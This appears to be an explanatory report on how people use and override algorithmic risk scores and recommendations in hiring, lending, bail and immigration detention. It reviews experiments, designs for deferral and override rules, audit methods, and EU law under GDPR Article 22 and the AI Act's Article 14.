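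The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The difference of one percentage point between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker model did better on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The 53% agreement rate is also puzzling, because recruiters who agreed that rarely with a model that was right 75% of the time would have had to catch nearly all of its mistakes to be right 75% of the time themselves.

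Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes a larger loss, which is that the better model alone would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more than the recruiters achieved with its help. They overrode it in about 26% of cases, and the break-even rule implies that only about 30% of those overrides corrected an error, so they would have done better to follow the model more. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and points out that the two descriptions also differed in wording. Dell’Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and the other "well". The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people adjust their effort to a model's reputation, but it gives little support for choosing a worse model.

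### Monitors who miss the worst errors

Many organisations expect a human monitor to accept most recommendations and correct the bad ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people do this. In Switzerland, 292 participants, mostly students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. For each of 20 profiles, they received a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

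The group that could adjust recommendations changed 63% of them, but its average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. It adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of the rest. Its adjustments to the least accurate quarter were also smaller (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest).

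Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". But the gap between 60% and 64% is small, and the monitors had little chance of doing better because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. If a student with a weak profile did very well, nothing on the screen would have shown that the recommendation was badly wrong. The experiment shows that the right to intervene is of little use to someone without outside information, but not that a monitor with such information would miss large errors.

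High agreement in a real system is also hard to interpret. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and they either confirm or modify its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. If the tool seldom predicts reoffending, staff could reject many of those predictions and still agree with it in nearly all cases, so these figures suggest over-reliance but don't establish it.

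### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

A change to US immigration software gives more direct evidence, because it altered the recommendations overnight while the people being assessed stayed the same. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk tool when they decide whether to detain someone or release them while their case continues. The tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor, until ICE removed the release recommendation on June 5, 2017. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often, so it then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

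Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including release on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and when they did order release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. If officers had been using their own judgement about risk, they would have had no reason to halve their releases, since the people they were assessing had not suddenly become more dangerous.

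Before the change, Hausman reports, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. This difference mattered more after the change, because the new software recommended detention in almost every case.

Over-reliance may not fully explain the officers' decisions. ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors, and an officer who knew that a person posed little risk might still have detained them because the agency wanted more detention. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly. Requiring a human decision in every case did little to counter the change, whatever the officers believed.

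The data did not include race or nationality, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some groups more than others. ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman could not use the data to separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

### Results across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

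Complementarity is a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, a model in 80%, and the doctor with the model's advice in 77%. The advice has helped the doctor, but the hospital would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone. To achieve complementarity, the doctor with the model's advice would have to be right in more than 80% of cases.

The results behind this average varied by task. MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place, reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in making decisions but showed promise in creative work. It also reports that they were more likely to succeed in tasks where people outperform AI on its own. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at spotting wrong advice about it. Bail, lending and hiring are decision tasks, and in many of them the model predicts at least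 as well as the person, so they meet both of the less promising conditions.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's language models, which outperform people at many more tasks. If the same pattern holds, adding a person will improve accuracy in fewer decisions, although dignity or accountability may still justify including one. The average is also a poor guide to any particular system, because many of the experiments put people and AI together without first working out which cases each handled better.

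### Sending each case to the person or the model

Under *deferral*, a rule sends each case either to a model or to a person, and whichever receives the case decides it alone, so people don't have to judge the model's advice case by case. An online forum, for example, might let a model handle obvious spam and send posts that could be either irony or abuse to a moderator. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts deferral with oversight, in which a person sees the model's prediction and accepts or rejects it.

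Let r(X) be a rule that uses the recorded information X. It equals 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the model. The aim is to choose the rule that minimises

average error = average of [(1 − r(X)) × model's error + r(X) × person's error].

Exactly one of the two terms counts in each case, so the best rule sends a case to the person whenever people make fewer errors than the model on cases with the same record.

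Suppose 70% of a bank's loan applications are routine and 30% are unusual, perhaps because the applicant is self-employed. The model is better at the routine ones and the loan officer at the unusual ones.

| | Routine cases (70%) | Unusual cases (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 10% | 40% | 19% |
| Officer's error rate | 20% | 25% | 21.5% |
| Best division | 10% (model) | 25% (officer) | 14.5% |

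The last figure is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%. In 1,000 applications, dividing the cases results in 145 errors, compared with 190 for the model alone and 215 for the officer alone. The officer is less accurate than the model overall but still improves the result, because the bank uses the officer only for cases where the model is weak.

The rule can missort some cases and still do better than the model alone. If it sent a fifth of each kind of case to the wrong decision-maker, the error rate would be 16.8%, still lower than the model's. The advantage would disappear only if it missorted about 39% of each kind.

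Staff time may change the best division of cases. Sending an unusual case to the officer prevents 0.15 errors on average, or about one error for every seven cases. If the officer's time on seven cases costs more than one error, the bank should leave unusual cases to the model. A designer can account for this by adding a cost for each case sent to a person.

A designer can also train the model and the rule together. Once the officer handles the unusual cases, the model can specialise in routine ones. Its accuracy across all cases might then fall while the bank's decisions improve.

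Deferral has two serious limits. First, the rule can use only recorded information, so it cannot send a case to the officer because of something only the officer would notice. If a routine applicant has just lost a job and the record does not show it, the model decides the case without anyone asking about the job. Second, designers need to know how often the person is wrong in each kind of case, which selective labels make hard to measure in bail and lending.

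### When the person's errors differ by group

A division of cases that lowers the average error can still harm one group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same mix of routine and unusual cases, and the model is equally accurate for both. The officer still errs in 25% of unusual cases on average, but less often for applicants from group A than for those from group B.

| Who decides | Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate | Average |
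|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Officer takes unusual cases and errs in 15% for A, 35% for B | 11.5% | 17.5% | 14.5% |
| Officer takes unusual cases and errs in 5% for A, 45% for B | 8.5% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Same officer takes only A's unusual cases | 8.5% | 19% | 13.75% |

In the second row, both groups do better than under the model alone, although they now differ by six points. In the third, group B does worse than it would without the officer. The average is 14.5% in both rows, so a designer who looked only at that figure would miss the difference between them.

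The rule in the last row has the lowest average error, but it gives applicants with unusual circumstances a human decision only if they are in group A. If the groups were racial, the rule could also face the same legal objection as a score that uses race. A bank might do better to find out why the officer makes more mistakes about group B. If prejudice is the cause, the bank could hide applicants' group on the files it sends, or give the files to a different officer.

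An officer might have the same error rate for two groups and still treat them differently, if most of the errors are refusals of good applicants in one group and acceptances of bad applicants in the other. The designer therefore has to count wrongful refusals and bad loans separately for each group.

### Advice fitted to the person who receives it

Deferral is unavailable where a person must make every decision, as in most courts. A designer can still choose what advice to give and when. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, start from the fact that a model's accuracy matters only where the person accepts its advice. If a(X) is the chance that the person accepts advice that contradicts their own view, then

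error of the final decision = a(X) × model's error + (1 − a(X)) × person's error.

Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time, and half of the judge's cases are thefts and half are assaults. The judge accepts contrary advice 90% of the time in theft cases and 10% of the time in assault cases.

| | Error in theft cases | Error in assault cases | Model's average error | Judge's average error with advice |
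|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Model 2 | 4% | 20% | 12% | 12.8% |

Model 2 is less accurate overall but leads to better decisions, because it is more accurate on the types of case where the judge accepts advice. An ordinary training method would select Model 1. The calculation assumes that, within each type of case, the judge is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice.

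Wolczynski and colleagues also account for the effort people spend on advice that contradicts them, since too much contradictory advice may lead people to ignore the system. Their program, TeamRules, adds a penalty for each contradiction and gives no advice when the person would probably reject it. It improved decisions in their tests, but those tests used simulated people.

The method could accommodate a person's prejudice. If a loan officer regularly rejected favourable advice about group B, the system would learn that such advice is useless and stop giving it. The record would then contain fewer overrides for anyone to question. A designer would have to limit how far the system can adapt to a person's habits.

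Designers can also choose whether a model should make the same kinds of mistakes as people. A model that makes different mistakes can improve decisions more. In the loan example, if the model's and officer's errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 4.4% of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore have an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 14.5% from deferral.

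People capture little of this potential. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) gave 901 participants advice from decision aids on people's ages, dating preferences or chances of reoffending. The aids were equally accurate overall, but some were wrong on questions that most people find hard and others on questions that most people find easy. Participants first answered 25 questions with feedback, so they could learn what the aid was like, and then 25 more for money.

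When an aid disagreed with them, participants were more likely to change their answer if the aid's mistakes resembled human ones. They also rated such aids as more accurate and useful. However, aids with unusual mistakes disagreed with participants more often and so had more influence overall. These aids raised participants' accuracy slightly more, but fell further short of the improvement they could have produced. People may distrust an aid that makes mistakes no person would make, even on the questions where they most need its help. Such a model may be better suited to deferral, which doesn't depend on people accepting its advice.

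### Six ways to show a risk score

The way an organisation presents a score can also affect decisions. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 online participants to predict defendants' behaviour and 732 to predict loan defaults. Each participant judged 40 real cases. One of six groups saw no score, and the other five saw the same model's score, each in a different format.

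Green and Chen gave each prediction a mark of 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so higher marks are better. They then measured how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each format covered:

gain = (format's average mark − unaided mark) / (model's mark − unaided mark).

A gain of 0% means that the score did not help at all, and 100% means that participants did as well as the model.

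| What participants saw | Gain in bail cases | Gain in loan cases |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 46% | 68% |
| The score after making their own prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The score, then the true outcome after each prediction | 1% | 33% |
| The score already filled in as their answer | Not significantly different from the score alone | Not significantly different from the score alone |
| The score with an explanation | Not significantly different from the score alone | Not significantly different from the score alone |

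Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the score worked best in both tasks. Even before they saw the score for a case, these participants predicted better than people who never saw any scores, apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases. Seeing the score then improved their predictions further.

The average mark in bail cases rose slightly, from 0.774 with the score alone to 0.782, about the gain a 1% better model would have achieved. The model on its own scored 0.803, so participants would still have done better by copying it.

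This format also reduced racial differences in how participants used the score. When participants saw only the score, their departures from it were 2.3 percentage points harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants, compared with 0.6 points when they made their own prediction first. Green and Chen report an even larger fall in a second measure, the racial gap in how much the score influenced participants when it was higher than the starting estimate. That comparison is less reliable because the starting estimate was the participant's own in this format and other people's average in the rest. A participant whose first estimate was biased could also look even-handed on this measure.

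Telling participants the outcome of each case harmed their predictions. An outcome is always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess what would happen instead of estimating a risk. In bail cases, the share of predictions that matched the score fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards. Training staff with past cases could cause the same mistake unless the training shows them many similar cases at once, such as ten defendants with a 30% risk, of whom three missed court.

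Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's in any format. When shown explanations, they relied more on the score's better predictions in loan cases but less on them in bail cases.

### Scores, recommendations and stated uncertainty

A recommendation can influence decisions much more than a score does, even when it adds no information. Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation to release made judges more lenient, although most were already using the risk levels it was based on. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, filling in the score as the default answer had no clear effect.

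The difference probably arises because officials are accountable for how they respond to a recommendation. The online participants had no superior to please and nobody to blame them. A judge who follows a recommendation has some protection if the decision goes wrong, and an ICE officer who departs from one can attract a supervisor's attention. An organisation that wants independent judgement should therefore show a score without a proposed action. Adding a recommendation can make decisions more consistent, but staff may then follow a bad cut-off too.

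Telling people a model's overall accuracy also changes how much they follow it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the more accurate model much more often, although they had also tried out the models and the descriptions differed in other ways. But people cannot tell from an overall figure which recommendations are wrong.

That requires people to know how uncertain the model is about each case. A probability contains some of this information, since 50% is a less certain prediction than 2%. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw such probabilities, and the uncertain ones still made their diagnoses worse. A hospital might therefore do better to show radiologists only the confident predictions and let them diagnose the other cases without the model, though the experiment did not test this. None of Green and Chen's formats added a statement of uncertainty to the score.

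### Why explanations have helped so little

Explaining the model's scores to participants made no significant difference to accuracy in either of Green and Chen's tasks. The explanations listed the facts that had pushed a score up or down. Many people expect explanations to help users spot a model's mistakes, and these could also have kept participants from counting the listed facts twice.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested a fuller explanation. The 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. The model added up a separate effect for each of six facts, so graphs could show participants exactly how temperature, wind or time of day changed the forecast. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% used it with the graphs and 60% without them. The average error across the whole experiment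 was 109 bikes with the graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Explanations may still be useful despite these results. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they observed on accuracy. They also showed participants the graphs only once, before the task, and the graphs described the model in general instead of explaining each forecast.

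What an explanation covers may matter more than how complete it is. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' demand forecasting experiment, a simple list of the algorithm's inputs helped participants because it showed them when to use their private information. The bike forecasters had no relevant information that the model lacked, so even a perfect explanation gave them little reason to change its forecast.

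### Forecasts that people can adjust

Letting people change a forecast slightly has a clearer effect on whether they use it. In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model, and made better predictions, when they could adjust its forecasts a little. Bohlen and colleagues repeated the test with their bike rental model, whose average error was about 80.

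| What participants could do | Chose to use the model | Average error (bikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all | 51% | 128 |
| Adjust them by up to 50 bikes or not use them | 74% | 110 |
| See them and change them freely | No choice required | 100 |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts helped mainly because it kept them from rejecting the model altogether. Those who rejected it had to predict without seeing its forecasts. The difference between limited and free adjustment was not statistically significant. All three groups did worse than the model on average, but 68 participants beat it, 67 of whom had access to its forecasts.

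Sele and Chugunova seem to have found the opposite, since their participants' errors rose when they could make adjustments. The two results are compatible because the alternatives to adjusting differed. Participants in Switzerland who could not adjust had to submit the recommendation, so any change moved them away from a forecast they would otherwise have used. Those in the bike experiment could refuse the model, and many did. The right to adjust therefore helps when people would otherwise ignore a good model, but reduces accuracy when they would otherwise follow it. It increased demand for the algorithm in Switzerland too, raising the share of choices favouring it over a human source by 7 percentage points from 66%.

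A limit on adjustments reduces the damage from bad overrides but also prevents good ones. With a limit of 10, the shop manager who knew a festival would raise sales from 100 to 200 would still be wrong by at least 90. Limits therefore suit settings where people rarely have important outside information, or where they can ask for an exception. They are also harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions. A judge who may move a risk score by five points can reverse the recommendation for a defendant close to the cut-off, but not for one far from it.

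Being able to adjust forecasts made people more willing to use a model, but these experiments do not show that it made them less likely to accept a bad forecast. It may also make people feel more responsible for the result and more confident in it. Sele and Chugunova's participants reported more confidence in their predictions when they could adjust the recommendations, although those predictions were slightly less accurate.

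### When AI prepares the material

All these formats depend on the advice being separate from the case, which generative AI can make impossible. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about tools such as ChatGPT. The recruiters generally believed that they made the final decisions, but AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates said.

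A recruiter who works this way cannot easily form an independent judgement first, because AI has already shaped the material they would judge. Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using the tools, because managers expected it or because applicants were using AI themselves. Some described a loss of skill, especially among junior staff, which would make mistakes harder to notice later.

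The interviews cannot show whether AI led to worse hires. Surati and colleagues did not measure how accurate the decisions were, and they looked for people who already used these tools. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Still, their accounts describe a kind of influence that a count of overrides would not capture. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the recruiter has no recommendation to override and may have no reason to go back to the recording.

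## Rules for overrides and legal duties of human oversight

An organisation that gives staff a model's advice has to decide who may override it, on what grounds, how often and with what review. Ideally, its rules would prevent bad overrides and allow good ones. But a rule that addresses one cause of bad overrides may not address another, and any rule that makes overriding harder also makes it easier to accept bad advice.

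### Approval and written reasons

One option is to require a supervisor's approval for overrides, as Allegheny County does when a child welfare worker wants to turn down a call labeled "mandatory". This mainly discourages overrides based on distrust or a passing impression, because the worker needs a reason that will convince someone else. It can also stop some prejudiced overrides if the supervisor does not share the prejudice.

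Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides takes up the supervisor's time and can also lead to worse decisions. Because staff need approval to depart from the recommendation but not to follow it, a worker with a real but modest doubt may let a bad recommendation stand. A supervisor who sees only the file may turn down a good override that rests on something the worker saw or heard. Supervisors may also have aims of their own. At the immigration agency ICE, for example, they became more likely to overrule releases after the software stopped recommending release. An organisation could make approval less one-sided by having supervisors also check a random share of the cases in which staff followed the model.

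Asking for a written reason takes less effort, but its value depends on what the reason must include. Kentucky's judges could satisfy the state's rule with a phrase such as "flight risk", which does little more than restate the decision. A better form would require people to state which fact justifies the override, whether the model already uses that fact, and how it changes the likely outcome. The second point guards against counting a fact twice, much as the list of inputs helped forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment.

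A form that records the reasons for an override can also help reviewers tell mistakes from decisions made with other aims. If a judge writes that he was lenient with a 19-year-old because of his age, a reviewer knows not to count the decision as a failed prediction. But written reasons protect only weakly against prejudice, because people can nearly always find a respectable reason, and a pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

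### A limited number of overrides

An organisation can also set a budget that limits how many recommendations each person may override. Suppose staff override 200 of every 1,000 recommendations and the organisation cuts this to 50. The table uses the break-even rule to show how many correct decisions staff gain or lose compared with always following the model.

| Share of overrides that are right without a cap | All 200 overrides | 50 of them, picked at random | The 50 strongest |
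|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −40 | −10 | +20 (if 70% are right) |
| 60% | +40 | +10 | +30 (if 80% are right) |

A cap on overrides improves the decisions of a person who is less accurate than the model, even if they cannot tell their good overrides from their bad ones, and helps more if they can. It makes the decisions of a person who is more accurate than the model worse either way. A cap therefore suits staff who override too often out of distrust or overconfidence. It does little about prejudice, since an officer can use all the permitted overrides on applicants from a favoured group.

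Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, use a mathematical model to work out how a caseworker should spend such a budget. In each period, a homelessness service has one place to give to one of two households. The standard rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can see how much each would benefit and may give it to the other. Need and benefit are unrelated in the model, so the other household would benefit more half of the time. A caseworker with k overrides left should use one when

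gain from overriding now ≥ value of k overrides in later periods − value of k − 1 overrides in later periods.

The right-hand side is the value of saving an override for later. This value is zero in the last period, so any gain then justifies using an override. With two periods and a single override, the value in the first period equals the average gain from an override in the second, counting the gain as zero when an override would not help.

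Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods, and gains are measured in weeks of stable housing. In each period, there is a 50% chance that the other household would benefit more. When it would, an override always gains 10 weeks in one city. In another city, it gains 4 weeks in 90% of such cases and 64 weeks in the other 10%, which also averages 10. Saving the override for the second period is therefore worth 5 weeks on average in both cities. In the first city, the caseworker should take a 10-week gain in the first period, so the chance of using the override then is 50%. In the second, the chance is only 5%, because the caseworker should use it in the first period only for a 64-week gain. A 4-week gain is less than the 5 weeks expected from waiting.

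If every gain doubled, the value of saving an override would double too, and neither percentage would change. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. For a given budget of overrides, the best rate of overriding depends on whether gains are all similar or mostly small with a few very large ones, not on their average size. Higher stakes alone are therefore no reason to use overrides faster.

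In the model, caseworkers always know what an override would gain, so no override does harm and a cap can only make things worse. The model therefore explains how to use a limited number of overrides, but gives no reason to cap them. The reason for a cap has to come from bad overrides like those in the table.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They used decision trees to reconstruct a standard assignment rule from the data, and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. Override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. The model predicts early use of overrides when gains are similar in size, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. The records do not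 show whether a formal cap on overrides would improve decisions. If staff used up a capped number early in the year, a household that arrived late might find none left.

### Wider discretion for people with a good record

A uniform cap on overrides does not account for differences in skill, which Angelova and colleagues found to be lasting among bail judges. A court or bank could let people override freely once their past overrides had proved accurate, and require everyone else to get approval. This addresses poor use of outside information more directly than a cap, because it does not restrict people who use that information well.

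The main drawback of giving wider discretion to people with good override records is the amount of evidence it requires. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has a 25% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right. The chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right is only about 3%, but among 62 such people, one or two would still be expected to do it. Bail decisions add the problem of selective labels, because courts can observe whether a defendant reoffends or misses court only if the defendant is released. A judge could therefore earn wider discretion by releasing people wisely and then use it to detain people needlessly.

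The reward could also lead staff who want more freedom to override only when they are almost certain, and to leave the model's answer in place in harder cases where their knowledge might still help. Good average accuracy can also hide worse decisions about one group, so the organisation would have to check accuracy by group before widening anyone's discretion.

### How to audit overrides

These rules all work better if the organisation knows which overrides were good, but an ordinary case file does not contain enough information to tell. An audit could proceed as follows.

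1. Save the model's prediction and recommendation for every case, along with the facts it used.
2. Record the person's own judgement before they see the advice.
3. Record the final decision and the reason for any override, including whether it rests on outside information or another aim.
4. Compare override rates between groups among people with the same score, separately for harsher and more lenient overrides.
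5. Check outcomes where they exist, and calculate what share of overrides corrected the model.
6. Draw a random sample of all cases, including those with no visible outcome, and ask experienced reviewers to judge them without knowing what the original decision was.

Recording a first judgement takes time but makes over-reliance visible. Suppose loan officers initially disagree with the model in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the bank later learns the right answer in all of them. The officers keep to their view in 80 cases and are right in 50. In the other 120 they switch to the model's answer, which is right in 84 and wrong in 36. A record of final decisions alone would show the 80 overrides, most of them good, but not the 36 cases in which an officer gave up the right answer.

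Comparing groups at equal scores can reveal a difference that overall rates hide. In the next example, officers overturn a quarter of recommended refusals in each group.

| Predicted risk of default | Group A: refusals overturned | Group B: refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 40 of 100 (40%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| Well above the cut-off | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
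| All | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

At both risk levels, officers are less likely to overturn a refusal for someone in group B. The totals match only because more of group B's applicants are near the cut-off, where overrides are common. The score bands also have to be narrow, because people who share a broad label such as Kentucky's "moderate" can have very different records.

The random sample limits the problem of selective labels, since it includes people whom the court detained or the bank refused. But reviewers can only give their opinion of those cases, and they may miss the same things as the staff they review. A lender could also approve a small random share of applicants just beyond the cut-off and see whether they repay. A court would find it much harder to justify the same experiment with defendants it considers dangerous.

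Even a careful audit cannot establish why someone overrode the model. A difference in override rates between groups with equal scores does not prove prejudice, and staff may not know or admit their motives when they record a reason. Equal override rates can also hide unfairness, because if the score overstates one group's risk, staff who treat equal scores equally will pass the error on. An audit of overrides also cannot show whether people decide better with the model than without it. To test that, the organisation would have to hide the advice in a random set of cases, as Dane County did.

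### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law leaves most of these choices to the organisation but sets some limits. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated this right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

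The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment weakens the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system in which a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights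 as trade secrets. It also said that its partners made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The Court also reasoned that applicants might otherwise be unable to find out how they were scored, since the credit agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and banks generally do not have that information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

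How much a lender relies on a score has thus become a legal question. A high rate of agreement between officers' decisions and the score is imperfect evidence of reliance, because the officers might often have made the same decisions without it. To show that its officers do not draw strongly on a score, a lender would need to compare their decisions with and without it.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court stressed that this arrangement would create a gap in protection. It is less clear how the reasoning applies to a bank that calculates its own score and has its own officer make the decision.

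The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament start only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, Article 22 remains in force as the Court interpreted it.

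### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 concerns individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help people make them. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as CV-sorting and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also lists law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice as high-risk.

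Article 14 requires the companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The design must also help them stay alert to "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

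Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires only awareness of the bias and puts the duty on the provider. Over-reliance happens at the deployer, where people's motivation and the way the organisation works contribute to it, perhaps as much as the system's design does. Awareness may also achieve little. In the European Commission's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make professionals warier of the discriminatory model than of the fair one.

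Laux and Ruschemeier argue that enforcement will also be difficult, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided. A log of staff's first judgements would help by showing how often they abandoned a view that differed from the system's, but the provision on automation bias does not require one. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people use AI.

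Automation bias is the only bias that the EU AI Act names. Article 14 does not mention people who distrust a good model, count facts twice or act on prejudice. A provider could meet its Article 14 duty with stern warnings that make staff override the model more often without making them better at judging when to do so.

Article 14 has a specific rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX GmbH, a German data protection firm. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Approval rules usually require staff to get a second opinion before rejecting a system's output, but this one requires it before they accept a match. The same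 design might suit other decisions in which following bad advice does the most harm, such as acting on a recommendation to detain someone.

### When the high-risk duties apply

As of December 2026, the oversight duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to cover uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

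| System | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to The Legal 500, these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The wording of the oversight duty has not changed since its adoption, according to *Article 14*, an unofficial edition of the text. A private lender whose scoring system is already in use may avoid the duty for years if it does not change the system's design, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the lender now.

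The same regulation makes it easier to audit overrides by group. Privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, which an auditor may need to compare groups. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The article does not require deployers to make these checks.

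The 2026 changes weakened the law's training requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the risk score experiments with Chen, argues that oversight rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe a human role. Green cites evidence that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect, such as catching a model's errors. If that is right, the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who could have overridden it, even though they, not the caseworker, chose the tool.

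Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm in the decision and provide evidence that people can perform the role planned for them. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this case through a democratic process.

ICE's detention tool illustrates Green's concern, because officers could override the tool's changed recommendations but seldom did. Under Green's procedure, the agency would have had to defend the tool in public, and it could not have relied on officers' power to override without showing that they used that power well.

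Other evidence suggests the premise is too broad. The judge in Dane County imposed less needless cash bail than following the tool's recommendations would have, and workers in Allegheny County kept a racial gap from widening, but both did so mostly by deciding as they would have without a tool. These results support keeping people in the decision, but they don't justify trusting people to monitor the tool.

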